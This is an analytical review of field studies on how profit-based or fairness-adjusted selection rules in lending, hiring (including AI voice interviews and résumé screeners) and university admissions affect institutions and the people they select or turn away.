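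Two of the three lenders could have raised the average profit margin on their loans by lending only to the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit. Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the study, puts the gain at 7.4 percentage points in South Africa and 8.6 in the Philippines. The Bosnian lender was the only one losing money on its marginal loans, but the models could not reliably predict which of its marginal applicants would be profitable.

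Such a policy would reduce access for the people small-loan programmes usually try to reach. Women and lower-income households would get fewer loans, and according to Altiorem so would less educated applicants.

Athey and colleagues then calculated the cost of preventing part of this. They divided applicants into five income bands and had the lender pick the most profitable third of each band. Suppose there are 900 applicants, 180 in each band. The lender's 300 best prospects might include 90 from the richest band and 30 from the poorest. The restriction makes the lender take 60 from each band, so it has to replace some good prospects among the rich with weaker ones among the poor.

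Altiorem reports that the restriction cuts the profit gained from targeting by about half in South Africa, from 7.4 to 3.6 points, and by 36% in the Philippines, from 8.6 to 5.5. The restriction covers only income, so the lender could still make fewer loans to women within each income band.

Since equal access does not show whether the loans help, Athey and colleagues also tried to estimate how targeting by profit would affect borrowers' incomes. They used the R-learner, which first removes the part of each person's income that the baseline data can predict and then looks for the kinds of people for whom loan approval explains the rest. The results were too imprecise to support any conclusion. In Altiorem's summary, the estimated rise in borrowers' income is 18% in South Africa, with a standard error of 31%, which gives a plausible range from a fall of 43% to a rise of 79%. In the Philippines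 the estimated rise is 47%, with a standard error of 37% and a plausible range from a fall of 26% to a rise of 120%.

The study's most important result is probably that the same trials were large enough to predict profit in two countries, but not large enough to predict whether borrowers gained. The study suggests that lenders' ability to predict profit will therefore improve faster than their ability to predict benefit to borrowers. A lender that adopts machine learning and changes nothing else may get better at finding profit without learning any more about its borrowers' welfare.

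### Egypt: the same loan helps some owners and harms others

Larger effects are easier to predict, and they seem more likely when the loans are large. *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2023) reports a trial with the Alexandria Business Association, a nonprofit Egyptian lender with more than 400,000 borrowers. Loan officers nominated existing customers they thought could handle a much bigger loan. The lender then offered half of the 1,004 approved applicants a loan four times as large as their last one and the other half a loan twice as large. Because every approved applicant was offered a loan, the trial measures the effect of a bigger loan compared with a smaller one.

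Twenty and thirty months later, the average effect on business profits was a 9% increase, which could be due to chance. This average combined large gains and large losses.

To find them, Bryan and colleagues used unusual data they had collected before the trial. Applicants had rated 50 statements about their personality on a scale from 1 to 5 and taken short tests of reasoning, memory and financial knowledge. The researchers split the sample at random into two halves. They trained a model on one half to predict who would benefit from the bigger loan, sorted the other half into quarters by predicted benefit, and compared the actual profits of people offered big and small loans within each quarter. They repeated this with 100 different splits and reported the median result. A person's own results therefore never influenced the prediction about that person, a check that the Nigerian study lacks.

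Among the quarter of borrowers with the highest predicted benefit, monthly profits rose by 55% of the average in the comparison group, with a standard error of 21 points. Among the quarter with the lowest, they fell by 52%, with a standard error of 23. The top quarter took on about two more employees per business and spent more at home. The bottom quarter cut about two employees per business, and the bigger loan made these borrowers 7 percentage points less likely to still be in business. When the researchers replaced profits with random numbers and repeated the analysis, the pattern disappeared.

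Only the personality and ability data distinguished the two groups. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in who benefited when they used the facts a lender normally collects, such as past profits, sector, age and repayment history. Adding those facts to the psychometric data made the predictions worse, because the model could not fully separate useful information from noise. CGAP reviewed 405 studies of credit and found that gains concentrate among borrowers with business experience. The Egyptian owners had been in business for 12 years on average and had each repaid at least three loans, yet a quarter of them lost about half their profits.

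This harm did not show up in repayment, because every borrower in the trial eventually repaid, including those whose profits collapsed. Borrowers in Egypt can face prison for default, which may partly explain this, although the lender had agreed not to pursue it for anyone in the trial. Borrowers with big loans paid late more often, but the lender earned more from the extra late fees than it lost by waiting for its money. Judged only by the lender's accounts, the bigger loans succeeded across the board.

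The usual ways of choosing who gets a bigger loan would also have picked the wrong people. Lenders tend to offer bigger loans to customers who did well with small ones, but among those who received the smaller loan, owners in the bottom quarter had higher profits than those in the top quarter. Loan officers' opinions were no better. Before the draw, they gave their expectations for 293 of the borrowers, and they thought the bigger loan would make default more likely for nearly 45% of the top quarter and only 25% of the bottom quarter. They did expect the top quarter to be more likely to increase its revenue, but they had little reason to act on that expectation because the lender at the time paid them no bonus if less than 97% of their portfolio was repaid. The lender later based the bonus on the profitability of an officer's whole portfolio.

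Bryan and colleagues suspect that the bottom quarter were too optimistic. These owners were more likely to agree with statements such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later". In the researchers' explanation, boldness is profitable with a small loan but leads to risks that lose money with a large one. They call the evidence for this explanation suggestive, and they could not test its assumption about risk directly.

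A lender would find the questionnaire hard to use, because the applicants who answered it knew their answers would not affect the loan. If the answers did count, applicants would soon learn to sound careful. Unlike the auction from Sadi and colleagues, a personality test has no price that gives applicants a reason to answer truthfully. The researchers also repeated some questions in later surveys, but the answers had changed so much that they gave up using the later ones for prediction.

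### When staff have to carry out the policy

An employee usually decides how to act on a score, and an experiment at two Philippine banks shows how much can go wrong at that step. The managers of FICO Bank and First Macro Bank, which also took part in the Manila trial, wanted to lend to poorer people without losing money. Karlan, Osman and Zinman (2018), in *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line*, helped them add ten simple questions to the loan application. A standard index uses the answers to estimate how likely a household is to be poor.

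All 27 microloan officers, in 20 branches, used the new form. In ten randomly chosen branches, trainers explained what the questions were for, reminded officers of the bank's social mission, and assured them that poverty did not make default more likely, given everything else on the form. In the other ten branches, trainers described the questions only as additional household information.

Over the next two years, the officers who had heard about the mission brought in no more poor applicants than the others. The average was about one per officer, out of 45 applications. The informed officers' applicants had incomes about 43% higher and assets about 72% higher, and the default rate on their loans was 3.4 percentage points higher.

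There were few officers, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The increase in defaults could be anywhere from 0.1 to 8.9 points. The income and asset differences are clearer, and are the opposite of what the managers intended.

Bonuses are the most likely explanation. Officers earned them for bringing in new loans and keeping repayments on time, but not for reaching the poor. Two years later, Karlan and colleagues surveyed 68 officers, most of whom had not taken part. The officers considered the profit side of their job more important and believed poor borrowers were less profitable, despite the bank's assurances. The researchers speculate that the trained officers may have used the ten questions to avoid poor applicants, but add that officers with more clients may have failed to keep up with collections.

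The officers had no welfare score, so the trial does not show what they would have done with one. But it suggests that giving staff such a score without changing their bonuses could produce the opposite of what the bank wanted. Having software apply the weighted rule would avoid this, but it would also exclude the officers' knowledge of applicants, which proved valuable in Bosnia and misleading in Egypt.

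### Why the cost estimates disagree

| Study | What the lender gives up | Compared with | What borrowers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* | 0.1% or 1% of profit | The rule with the highest predicted profit | 11% or 61% more predicted well-being |
| *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare*, equal weights | 27% of profit | The rule with α = 0.1 | Almost 300% more predicted well-being |
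| Athey and colleagues | About half of the added profit margin | Lending to the most profitable third of applicants | Equal lending rates across income bands |
| Bryan and colleagues | No loan losses, but the cost of a longer survey | Bigger loans for everybody who qualified | An effect on monthly business profits about 46 percentage points higher |

Much of the disagreement comes from the estimates' different starting points. The Nigerian estimate starts at the peak of the lender's predicted profit, where small changes reduce profit only slightly. In the earlier loan example, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 reduced profit by 0.25% and raised borrowers' gains by 4%. The ratio of borrowers' gains to lost profit is far higher in the Nigerian estimate, partly because its gains are percentages of a number near zero.

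Athey and colleagues measure a much larger step, from no restriction on income to complete balance. If the frontier has the same shape as in the loan example, going halfway would cost about a quarter as much, or roughly 1 point of margin in South Africa instead of 3.8. Balance also looks expensive because they compare it with unrestricted targeting. The balanced policy loses half of the gain from targeting, but it still leaves the South African lender 3.6 points better off than with no targeting. A lender that has never used such models could adopt the balanced version and both increase its profit and strengthen its claim to fairness.

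The Egyptian lender appears to lose almost no money by choosing the owners who would benefit, because every borrower repaid. In a country where people whose businesses fail default on their loans, the lender would have its own reason to avoid the bottom quarter, so its interests would be even closer to the borrowers'. But a lender that depends on late fees might prefer customers who struggle.

The studies also count different things as welfare. If the Nigerian researchers had used income instead of well-being, the average effect would have been about zero, and they might have found no welfare gains that the lender could get by giving up profit. Balancing lending across income bands is easy to check because it needs no prediction of welfare, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a helpful loan from a harmful one. In Bosnia, it would have meant more loans to poorer households like those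 that cut their spending on food.

CGAP warns that evaluations lasting 18 months to three years often miss both the gains from investment, which build up over successive loans, and the slowly accumulating harm from repeated borrowing for everyday expenses. It finds that this harm falls mainly on very poor households. The Nigerian score predicted the largest gains for people with the lowest credit scores. Both findings may be correct, because these people are not necessarily the poorest, but the three-month index would miss any harm that came later.

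The estimates also differ in precision. Bryan and colleagues tested their predictions on people left out of the model's training data, and even so the gain in the top quarter could plausibly be anything from about 14% to 96%. Athey and colleagues were similarly cautious about borrowers' incomes and drew no conclusion. The Nigerian figures, the cheapest to produce, have had no comparable check, and the error bound from Rolf and colleagues provides little reassurance when welfare scores are this noisy.

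A lender risks little by giving up 0.1% of profit to try this. But the borrowers it adds have low credit scores, and if the predicted benefit turns out to be noise, they are the ones who end up with a default on their record.

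## Field studies of hiring: employers' results and applicants' outcomes

In lending, both sides' results depend mainly on whether the borrower repays and how the loan affects them. Hiring also has costs before anyone gets the job, because the employer pays staff to read applications and hold interviews, and loses output while the post is empty. The employer's result then depends on how well the new employee works and how long they stay.

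An applicant's payoff depends on whether they get an offer, the pay, how well the job suits them, and the time they spend applying. The weighted rule sets the value of a rejection at zero, which is roughly right for a loan application that takes a few minutes on a phone. But someone who spends an hour on an interview and gets no offer is worse off than if they had never applied.

Field studies measure only parts of these payoffs, and none of the main results below concerns pay. How long new workers stay is probably the most informative single measure, because a short stay wastes the employer's training and often means that the job did not suit the worker. The studies differ mostly in whether employers gain information about applicants, lose it, or make applicants spend time supplying it.

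### Job tests in 1,363 stores

Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a US retail chain whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a job test over a year. They found that the median time workers stayed rose by at least 10%, with similarly large gains among minority and other workers. The test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, although minority applicants scored worse on it.

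Their explanation is that the managers' informal judgements had already been right on average about each group. Suppose managers used to hire 10 of every 100 white applicants and 7 of every 100 Black applicants after a short conversation, and that a perfect test would also select 10 and 7. The test then changes which people in each group are hired but not how many. It would have raised Black applicants' share of hires if managers had underrated them, and lowered that share if managers had overrated them.

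When the number of jobs is fixed, each better-suited worker hired takes the place of another applicant. Many of the displaced applicants would probably have left the job soon, so their loss is likely smaller than the gain to the workers hired in their place. They still lose some months of wages, and the study does not measure what they did instead.

Managers can also lose the benefit of a job test by overriding it. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which managers who overrode a test hired people who left sooner than those they would have hired by following it.

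### Laws that hide criminal records

"Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about criminal records until late in the hiring process. They are named after the box on application forms that people with a record have to tick. They are meant mainly to help people with records find work, but also to reduce racial gaps in employment.

In *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) compared US states and cities that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. They found that under these laws, young Black men with low skills became 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job (a fall of about 5%), and young Hispanic men with low skills became 2.3 points less likely (about 3%). They attribute these declines to statistical discrimination, in which employers judge a person by their group's average when they lack information about the individual.

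Suppose an employer interviews anyone with at least a 0.7 chance of being a good hire. The chance is 0.8 for people without a record and 0.5 for people with one. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 10 in A and 40 in B have a record.

| What the employer does | Interviews, group A | Interviews, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sees each person's record | 90 | 60 |
| Cannot see records and judges by group average | 100 | 0 |
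| Cannot see records and ignores the group | 100 | 100 |

The average chance is 0.77 in group A and 0.68 in group B, so an employer that goes by group averages interviews all of A and none of B. Ten people with records gain an interview, and 60 people without records lose theirs. An employer that obeys anti-discrimination law and ignores the group sees an overall average of 0.725 and interviews everyone, as the lawmakers hoped. The effect of the law depends on how many employers go by group averages.

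The evidence on "ban the box" laws, which restrict when employers can ask about criminal records, is divided. According to *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, an article in the Washington Examiner, a field experiment by Agan and Starr found that employers who used to ask about records turned to racial profiling once they could not. But Shoag and Veuger, whom the article also cites, concluded that the laws help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women, who are less likely to have a conviction. Doleac reports a fall in employment that lasted several years and that earlier trends do not explain. In a brief based on Doleac and Hansen's paper, the Cato Institute says that giving employers more information, including criminal records and drug tests, has helped Black job-seekers in other studies.

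Even if the laws reduce Black and Hispanic employment, they may help some people with records, because an employer that meets a candidate first may disregard an old conviction. But employers can still check records before making a final offer, so many applicants with records may just be rejected later, after spending time on an interview.

### A résumé screener that values learning

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed a way for an employer to learn about kinds of applicant it has rarely hired. They used 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and 10% of its interviews led to a hire.

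An ordinary screening model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. Li and colleagues' model ranks them by the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 0.20. The company has interviewed many people like the first, so the plausible range is 0.17 to 0.23. It has interviewed few people like the second, so the range is 0.05 to 0.35. The ordinary model ranks them equally, while Li and colleagues' model ranks the second higher. If applicants like the second then do badly in interviews, their estimate falls and the model stops selecting them. If they do well, the company has found good workers it was missing.

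| Who chooses the applicants to interview | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

To hire 100 people, the company would need to interview about 1,000 applicants chosen by its recruiters, 310 chosen by the ordinary model or 370 chosen by the exploring model. The exploring model gives the company a better result than its recruiters do and selects more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews. It needs about 60 more interviews per 100 hires than the ordinary model, but the company should make up part of that difference later through better predictions.

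These estimates come from records rather than a live trial, so they face the selective labels problem. Li and colleagues know who got the job only among applicants the recruiters interviewed. The percentages in the last column depend on the assumption that applicants who weren't interviewed would have done as well as similar applicants who were. This assumption is more plausible here than in the Bosnian lending trial, because the recruiters chose whom to interview without meeting the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not.

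Li and colleagues also used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some stricter than others, to study marginal applicants, those whom only a lenient recruiter would have interviewed. Among these, applicants the exploring model scored highly were more likely to get the job and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. The applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

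"Hired" here means the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, so the measure includes the applicant's own judgement that the job was worth taking. It provides little information about how well people did in the job, although higher model scores were also associated with better performance ratings and with promotion in the small group for which the company had such data.

The company's payoff in the model is a hire minus the cost of an interview, and it leaves out applicants' gains. The exploring model favours people who are unfamiliar to the company, who are not necessarily those who need the job most. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and sex from it, Black, Hispanic and female applicants still got a larger share of interviews than the recruiters gave them. The main difference from the full version was that Asian applicants, who already made up 58% of the pool, got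 a larger share and white applicants got a smaller one.

### Interviews with an AI voice agent

An employer can also get more information by interviewing more thoroughly. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this with a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, which pay about $280 to $435 a month. The firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters and disclosed that it was an AI. Applicants also took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter made every decision.

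| Of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still worked there a month later | 46 | 54 |

The firm's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do no better than they did, but it covered more topics per interview, 6.8 on average compared with 5.5. The extra offers may instead have come from recruiters being more lenient when they judged interviews they had not conducted themselves. They did give the AI's interviews higher scores, but they relied less on those scores and more on the language test. If leniency alone explained the extra offers, the additional hires should have left sooner. But in both groups, about 82% of the people who started work were still there after a month, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a later version that the hired workers' productivity did not decline.

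Applicants seem to have gained too. The recruiters accept everyone above a quality bar rather than filling a fixed number of places, so an extra offer to one applicant did not directly take one from another. Of the people who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and they had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a human. According to Chicago Booth Review, the likely reasons for choosing the AI were convenience, a more standardised interview and a belief that the AI would be fairer. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported sex discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so this difference is less certain than the job results.

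Some applicants fared worse. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the person did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system failed. The people hired also waited longer to start, a median of 22 days after applying compared with 19, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted.

The firm saved little money on interviews and gained mostly from the additional workers. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in the Philippines at about $2.50 and of an AI interview at $1.30 to $3.03, plus a set-up fee of $10,000. The firm would recover the fee after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and never at the highest.

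*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review, points out that these results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. A month is also a short time in an industry where, by some US estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

### When the interview is an extra hurdle

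The Philippine applicants faced an interview either way. But employers can also use cheap AI interviews to question people whom they would otherwise have judged by résumé alone, which takes more of those applicants' time.

Aka and colleagues ran two trials with micro1, a recruitment platform that employs two of the study's authors. In the first, 1,108 applicants for software and data jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether the recruiter would see the AI's report. Managers who did not know whether the recruiter had seen a report then interviewed the people on the recruiters' shortlists. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 34 percentage points.

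The report mainly helped skilled people with weaker résumés, whom the recruiters would otherwise have missed. It also exposed false claims. In the second trial, 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill on their résumé that the AI found no sign of. An independent developer who checked 60 interviews agreed with the AI's skill ratings 96% of the time. Such checks help honest applicants, because exaggerating no longer puts other applicants on equal terms with them.

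The second trial required 25,536 of the 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job to take the interview. Each group supplied 35 finalists. About 54% of the finalists from the interview group passed, compared with 34% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Only a quarter of those invited completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes.

At 35 minutes each, those 6,403 people spent about 3,700 hours on interviews. Of them, 35 became finalists and 19 passed. If all 19 got a job, each person who completed the interview had about a 0.3% chance of getting one. Somebody who values an hour at $15 would find the interview worthwhile only if the job were worth about $2,900 more to them than their alternatives. A first programming job could easily be worth that much, so the requirement is not plainly unfair to the average participant. But each additional invitation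 costs the employer almost nothing, so it has no reason to stop inviting people.

Five months later, 22% of the people who had completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had dropped out. Aka and colleagues read this as a sign that motivated job-seekers are more likely to finish. The difference doesn't show that the interview helped anyone find work, because people chose whether to complete it.

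Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, measured how many applicants drop out when asked to interview. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% continued. The share was 68% for a live online interview with a person and 40% for recording answers to five questions with no interviewer.

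The employer lost strong applicants as well as weak ones. Among applicants whose résumés scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link but 44% recorded an interview. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. Telling applicants that an AI would judge them made little difference, so they seem to have objected mainly to the recording. In a separate experiment with 606 people in similar occupations, participants considered recorded interviews less fair and assumed that the employer had invited more competitors.

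Among applicants who did record answers, the AI seems to have judged better than the recruiters did. Avery and colleagues had both score the same 1,019 interviews and looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7 percentage point higher chance of a new job, compared with 4 points for a recruiter's score. Recruiters tended to score all five answers close to the first one, so the later questions added little.

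The AI scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and their lead over the recruiters' scores was only borderline statistically significant in a direct comparison. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so the scores may partly predict how other employers' software would rate an applicant.

The two sets of scores would also have selected different applicants. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's, while underrepresented racial minorities made up 30% and 37%. If the AI's ranking is also more accurate, an employer that switched to it would gain by interviewing more women and minority applicants, as in Li and colleagues' estimates, but the men who lost their places would be worse off.

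Most tests of language models that screen résumés do not measure results for employers or applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had models score fictitious candidates for 6,007 real job postings, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 210 constructed résumés. Such audits can reveal that a model treats equally qualified people differently, but they cannot track whether applicants take jobs or leave them, because the applicants are invented. An audit of about 497,000 real records from a public employment service, described in the 2026 review, found differences by salary, age and combinations of characteristics even though overall rates were equal.

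### Whose interests the rules count

| Study | Measure of the employer's result | Measure of the applicants' result | Are applicants' interests part of the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and Scarborough | How long workers stay | Hiring of minority applicants | No |
| Doleac and Hansen | None | Employment by group | Yes, through a ban on asking |
| Li and colleagues | Hires per interview | Interviews by race and sex | No |
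| Jabarian and Henkel | Job starts, retention, cost | Offers, survey answers, choice of interviewer | Only where applicants could choose |
| Aka and colleagues | Finalists who pass | Completion, later jobs | No |
| Avery and colleagues | Size of the pool, accuracy of scores | Completion, perceived fairness | No |

The job tests and the Philippine interviews are the clearest cases of employers and applicants both gaining from better information. The employers kept workers longer or found more of them, and no group of applicants measurably lost. The exploring résumé screener probably belongs with them, but only because the company's recruiters were choosing so badly. A company that already used the ordinary model would get fewer hires per interview if it switched.

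The recorded and compulsory AI interviews give employers information, largely by using applicants' time. Lawmakers wanted ban-the-box laws to help people with records at a small loss to employers. If Doleac and Hansen are right, employers shifted much of that loss to young Black and Hispanic men, including those with no record. The ban was the only one of these rules designed mainly for applicants, but it gave employers no reason to value the people it was meant to help.

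Nobody in these studies put an explicit weight on applicants' welfare when choosing whom to hire. An employer could start by weighing applicants' time, which is much easier to measure than the value of a job. In the second trial by Aka and colleagues, 287 people met the platform's standard for passing the AI interview, and the recruiters needed 35. Halving the invitations would have saved applicants roughly 1,900 hours and still left about 140 qualified people to choose from. The finalists might have been slightly weaker, but Aka and colleagues estimate that even the nearly threefold difference in size between their two applicant groups accounts for at most 4.5 percentage points of the gap in pass rates.

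## Field studies of admissions: who gains when a fixed number of places is reallocated

A full university has to turn somebody away for each extra person it admits, whereas the Philippine recruitment firm could hire everybody who met its standard. To judge a change in the university's admissions rule, we therefore need to know how much the newly admitted person gains, how much the displaced person loses, and how much the university's own results change. In the earlier example, giving Anna's place to Ben helped Ben more than it hurt Anna, but the university could expect fewer graduates.

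Most studies of selective universities estimate only the average benefit of getting in, so they can't show whether the newcomers gain more than the people they replace. Changes in the law in Texas, California and Brazil have let researchers study both groups.

### Texas: the top tenth of every high school

In 1996 a federal court barred public universities in Texas from considering race in admissions. The state legislature responded by guaranteeing a place at any public university to students in the top 10% of their high school class, starting with the class of 1998. Texas schools are highly segregated by race and income, so legislators expected the top tenth of every school to be more diverse than the top scorers statewide. The guarantee mattered mostly at the University of Texas at Austin, the most selective campus. By 2003, 70% of its first-year students from Texas high schools had entered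 under the rule.

Black, Denning and Rothstein (2020), in *Winners and Losers?*, estimated how Texas's top ten percent rule affected the students who gained places and those who lost them. The state had not recorded class rank before the rule, so they trained a random forest to predict who was in the top tenth from test scores, courses and absences. The likely winners were students in the predicted top tenth at schools that had rarely sent anybody to Austin. The likely losers were good students outside the top tenth at "feeder" schools, which had sent many. The researchers compared how each group's results changed after 1997 with the change among students the rule hardly affected.

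| Change after the rule, in percentage points | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at UT Austin | +5.3 | −3.7 |
| Earned a degree from UT Austin within six years | +3.9 | −2.1 |
| Earned a degree from any Texas public university within six years | +3.7 | −0.1 |

These are averages over everybody in each group, and most of them would not have gone to Austin under either rule. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough graduation rate for the students whose enrollment depended on the rule. About 74% of the additional students graduated from Austin, close to the campus average of 75%, while only about 57% of the students they replaced would have graduated there. The university therefore gained about 0.17 graduates for each reallocated place, whereas Anna and Ben's university would have lost from the exchange.

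The winners were also better prepared, with state test scores around the 85th to 89th percentile, compared with the 75th to 80th for the losers. Much of the rule's effect came from strong students who had not applied before but were persuaded to by the guarantee and the letters sent to parents. Black and colleagues identified the winners mainly by their test scores, so they could not study students with excellent grades and poor scores, for whom the exchange may have looked less favourable.

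The winners earned about 5.5% more nine to eleven years after high school, but the difference had disappeared by years thirteen to fifteen. In a later summary, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2022) say the earnings result depends more than the others on estimation choices. They found no fall in the losers' earnings.

The estimate for the losers does not rule out substantial harm to some of them. Their graduation rate fell by 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6, so the true change could plausibly be a fall of 1.3 points. If that drop were entirely among the 3.7% who no longer went to Austin, about a third of them would have missed a degree they would otherwise have earned.

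Most of the students who lost a place at Austin went to other public universities in Texas, and about a third went to community colleges. These campuses had room, unlike Austin. If every campus had been full, these students would have displaced others, and some people would have ended up with no place at all. Black and colleagues also suspect that support from family and school made the choice of college matter less for the students who lost a place. They add that the publicity may have persuaded some of the winners to go to college at all, in which case attending Austin explains less of their gains.

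The rule reached fewer people than its text suggests. At the schools that had sent the fewest people to Austin, the share of likely top-tenth students who enrolled there rose from under 1% to nearly 8%, so more than nine in ten still did not enrol. The Hechinger Report's *Texas top 10 policy didn't expand number of high schools feeding students* describes an analysis of 20 years of data that found little improvement for schools without a history of sending students to the top campuses. Austin has since narrowed the guarantee because of high demand. According to Research for Action's *Texas Top 10 Rule* (2026), it covers the top 5% from autumn 2026, and the university can limit these students to 75% of each class.

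### California: the end of affirmative action

Until 1997 the University of California gave an advantage to Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. Its Berkeley campus ranked applicants on an index of grades and test scores with a maximum of 8,000. In one year it guaranteed a place to anybody who scored above 7,150, or above 6,500 if they belonged to one of these minority groups. This is a group-specific threshold, as in Su's model with a higher utility for minority students. Proposition 209, which voters approved in 1996, banned the practice starting with the 1998 admissions round.

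Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked all first-year applicants from 1994 to 2002 to national degree records and Californian wages. He compared minority applicants with white and Asian applicants who had similar academic records, before and after Proposition 209 banned affirmative action.

Minority applicants moved to less selective universities. Among the quarter with the weakest records, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points. Across all minority applicants, average wages between ages 24 and 34 fell by about 5%, or $1,800 a year. Hispanic applicants accounted for this loss. Bleemer found no fall in the wages of Black applicants, although their smaller numbers make that estimate less certain. Many minority applicants would have gone to the same university with or without the ban,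 so those who changed university because of it probably lost much more.

Minority applicants' wages had already been falling relative to other applicants' before the ban, which could exaggerate the ban's estimated effect. Bleemer also ranked each minority applicant's wages against those of slightly older college graduates from minority groups in California. This removed the earlier trend and left a sudden drop of about one percentile in 1998, worth roughly $1,940 a year.

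Bleemer also studied the other side of the exchange, using white and Asian applicants to Berkeley in 1996 and 1997. Berkeley admitted nearly everybody above its index threshold and about half of those just below it. By their early thirties, applicants just below the threshold had done as well as those just above it in both wages and graduate study. Most had gone to other strong campuses, such as Los Angeles, or to universities in other states. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate loss, and they describe applicants on the edge of admission to Berkeley, who usually have excellent alternatives.

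Bleemer estimates that the ban also discouraged about 1,150 Black and Hispanic students a year from applying to the university, and that nearly 80% of them would probably have got into at least one campus. The wage figures cover only applicants, so they leave out these students' losses.

### California: the top 4% of every high school

From 2001 to 2011, the University of California gave a race-neutral admissions advantage to students in the top 4% of their high school class. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (Bleemer, 2021) compares applicants just above and just below each high school's grade cut-off. At high schools with low test scores, the policy led more than one in ten of the barely eligible applicants to attend one of four fairly selective campuses (San Diego, Davis, Irvine and Santa Barbara) instead of less selective public colleges.

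These students' average test score was at the 12th percentile for their new campuses, yet about 75% graduated, compared with 77% of all students there. Attending one of the four campuses raised their chance of earning a degree within five years by about 30 percentage points. Those who went to Davis earned about $25,000 a year more in their mid-twenties, while the wage estimates for the other three were positive but imprecise.

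A revised version, Bleemer (2024), instead reports the wage gain as more than $1,000 a year for each percentage point by which the new university's graduation rate exceeded the old one's, or over $20,000 a year for a 20-point difference. A return this large is probably specific to this group of about 600 students a year, who had the best grades in schools that offered them few opportunities.

No cut-off identifies the people these students displaced, so Bleemer simulated how applicants and campuses would have behaved without the policy. The displaced students' families had about $20,000 more income on average, and the students were 15 percentage points less likely to belong to an underrepresented minority. In the model, applicants whom universities ranked higher did not benefit more from a selective campus. If that is right, the displaced students lost no more than the newcomers gained, but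 this comparison depends on the model rather than on observed results.

### Brazil: half of all federal places

Brazil's federal universities charge no tuition and are usually the best in their states. A 2012 law required them to reserve half of the places in every degree programme for students from public high schools, who make up 81% of high school graduates. Some of these places go to students from low-income families and to Black, brown and Indigenous students. Each programme has separate cut-offs on the national entrance exam for reserved and open places. On average, the reserved cut-off is 41 points lower, a little over half a standard deviation.

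*Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admissions Systems* (Barahona, Dobbin and Otero, 2023) uses the two cut-offs to estimate the value of a place for each group. Public-school students who took up their first-choice programme through a reserved place were 7.6 percentage points more likely to be in college four years later than similar students who had just missed it. Their projected lifetime earnings were about 20% higher, with a plausible range from zero to 44%. Among those competing for open places, the estimated effect on earnings was a 3% loss, with a plausible range from a 27% loss to a 29% gain.

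Applicants just below the open cut-off had better alternatives. About 42% of applicants from private schools who don't enrol at a federal university go to a private college, compared with 28% of those from public schools, and the colleges they choose charge 59% more.

These results cover only people near a cut-off. A quota this large also affects people who score further from it, and a student displaced from one programme may take a place from somebody in another. Barahona and colleagues simulated the full quota in the state of Minas Gerais. In the simulation, public-school students gained 1.02% of projected lifetime earnings on average, other students lost 1.34%, and the total fell by 0.014%. No loss for other students was visible at the cut-off, so small trials at the margin can miss the losses from a large reallocation.

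An earlier version, Otero, Barahona and Dobbin (2021), put the gain at 1.16%, the loss at 0.93% and the total at +0.1%. It is therefore uncertain whether total income rose or fell, but in both versions one group's gain nearly equals the other's loss. On these figures, anyone who values a unit of income noticeably more when it goes to public-school students than to private-school students would favour the quota. All of the earnings are projected from what earlier students from each programme earned, which assumes that the quota did not change what a degree is worth to employers.

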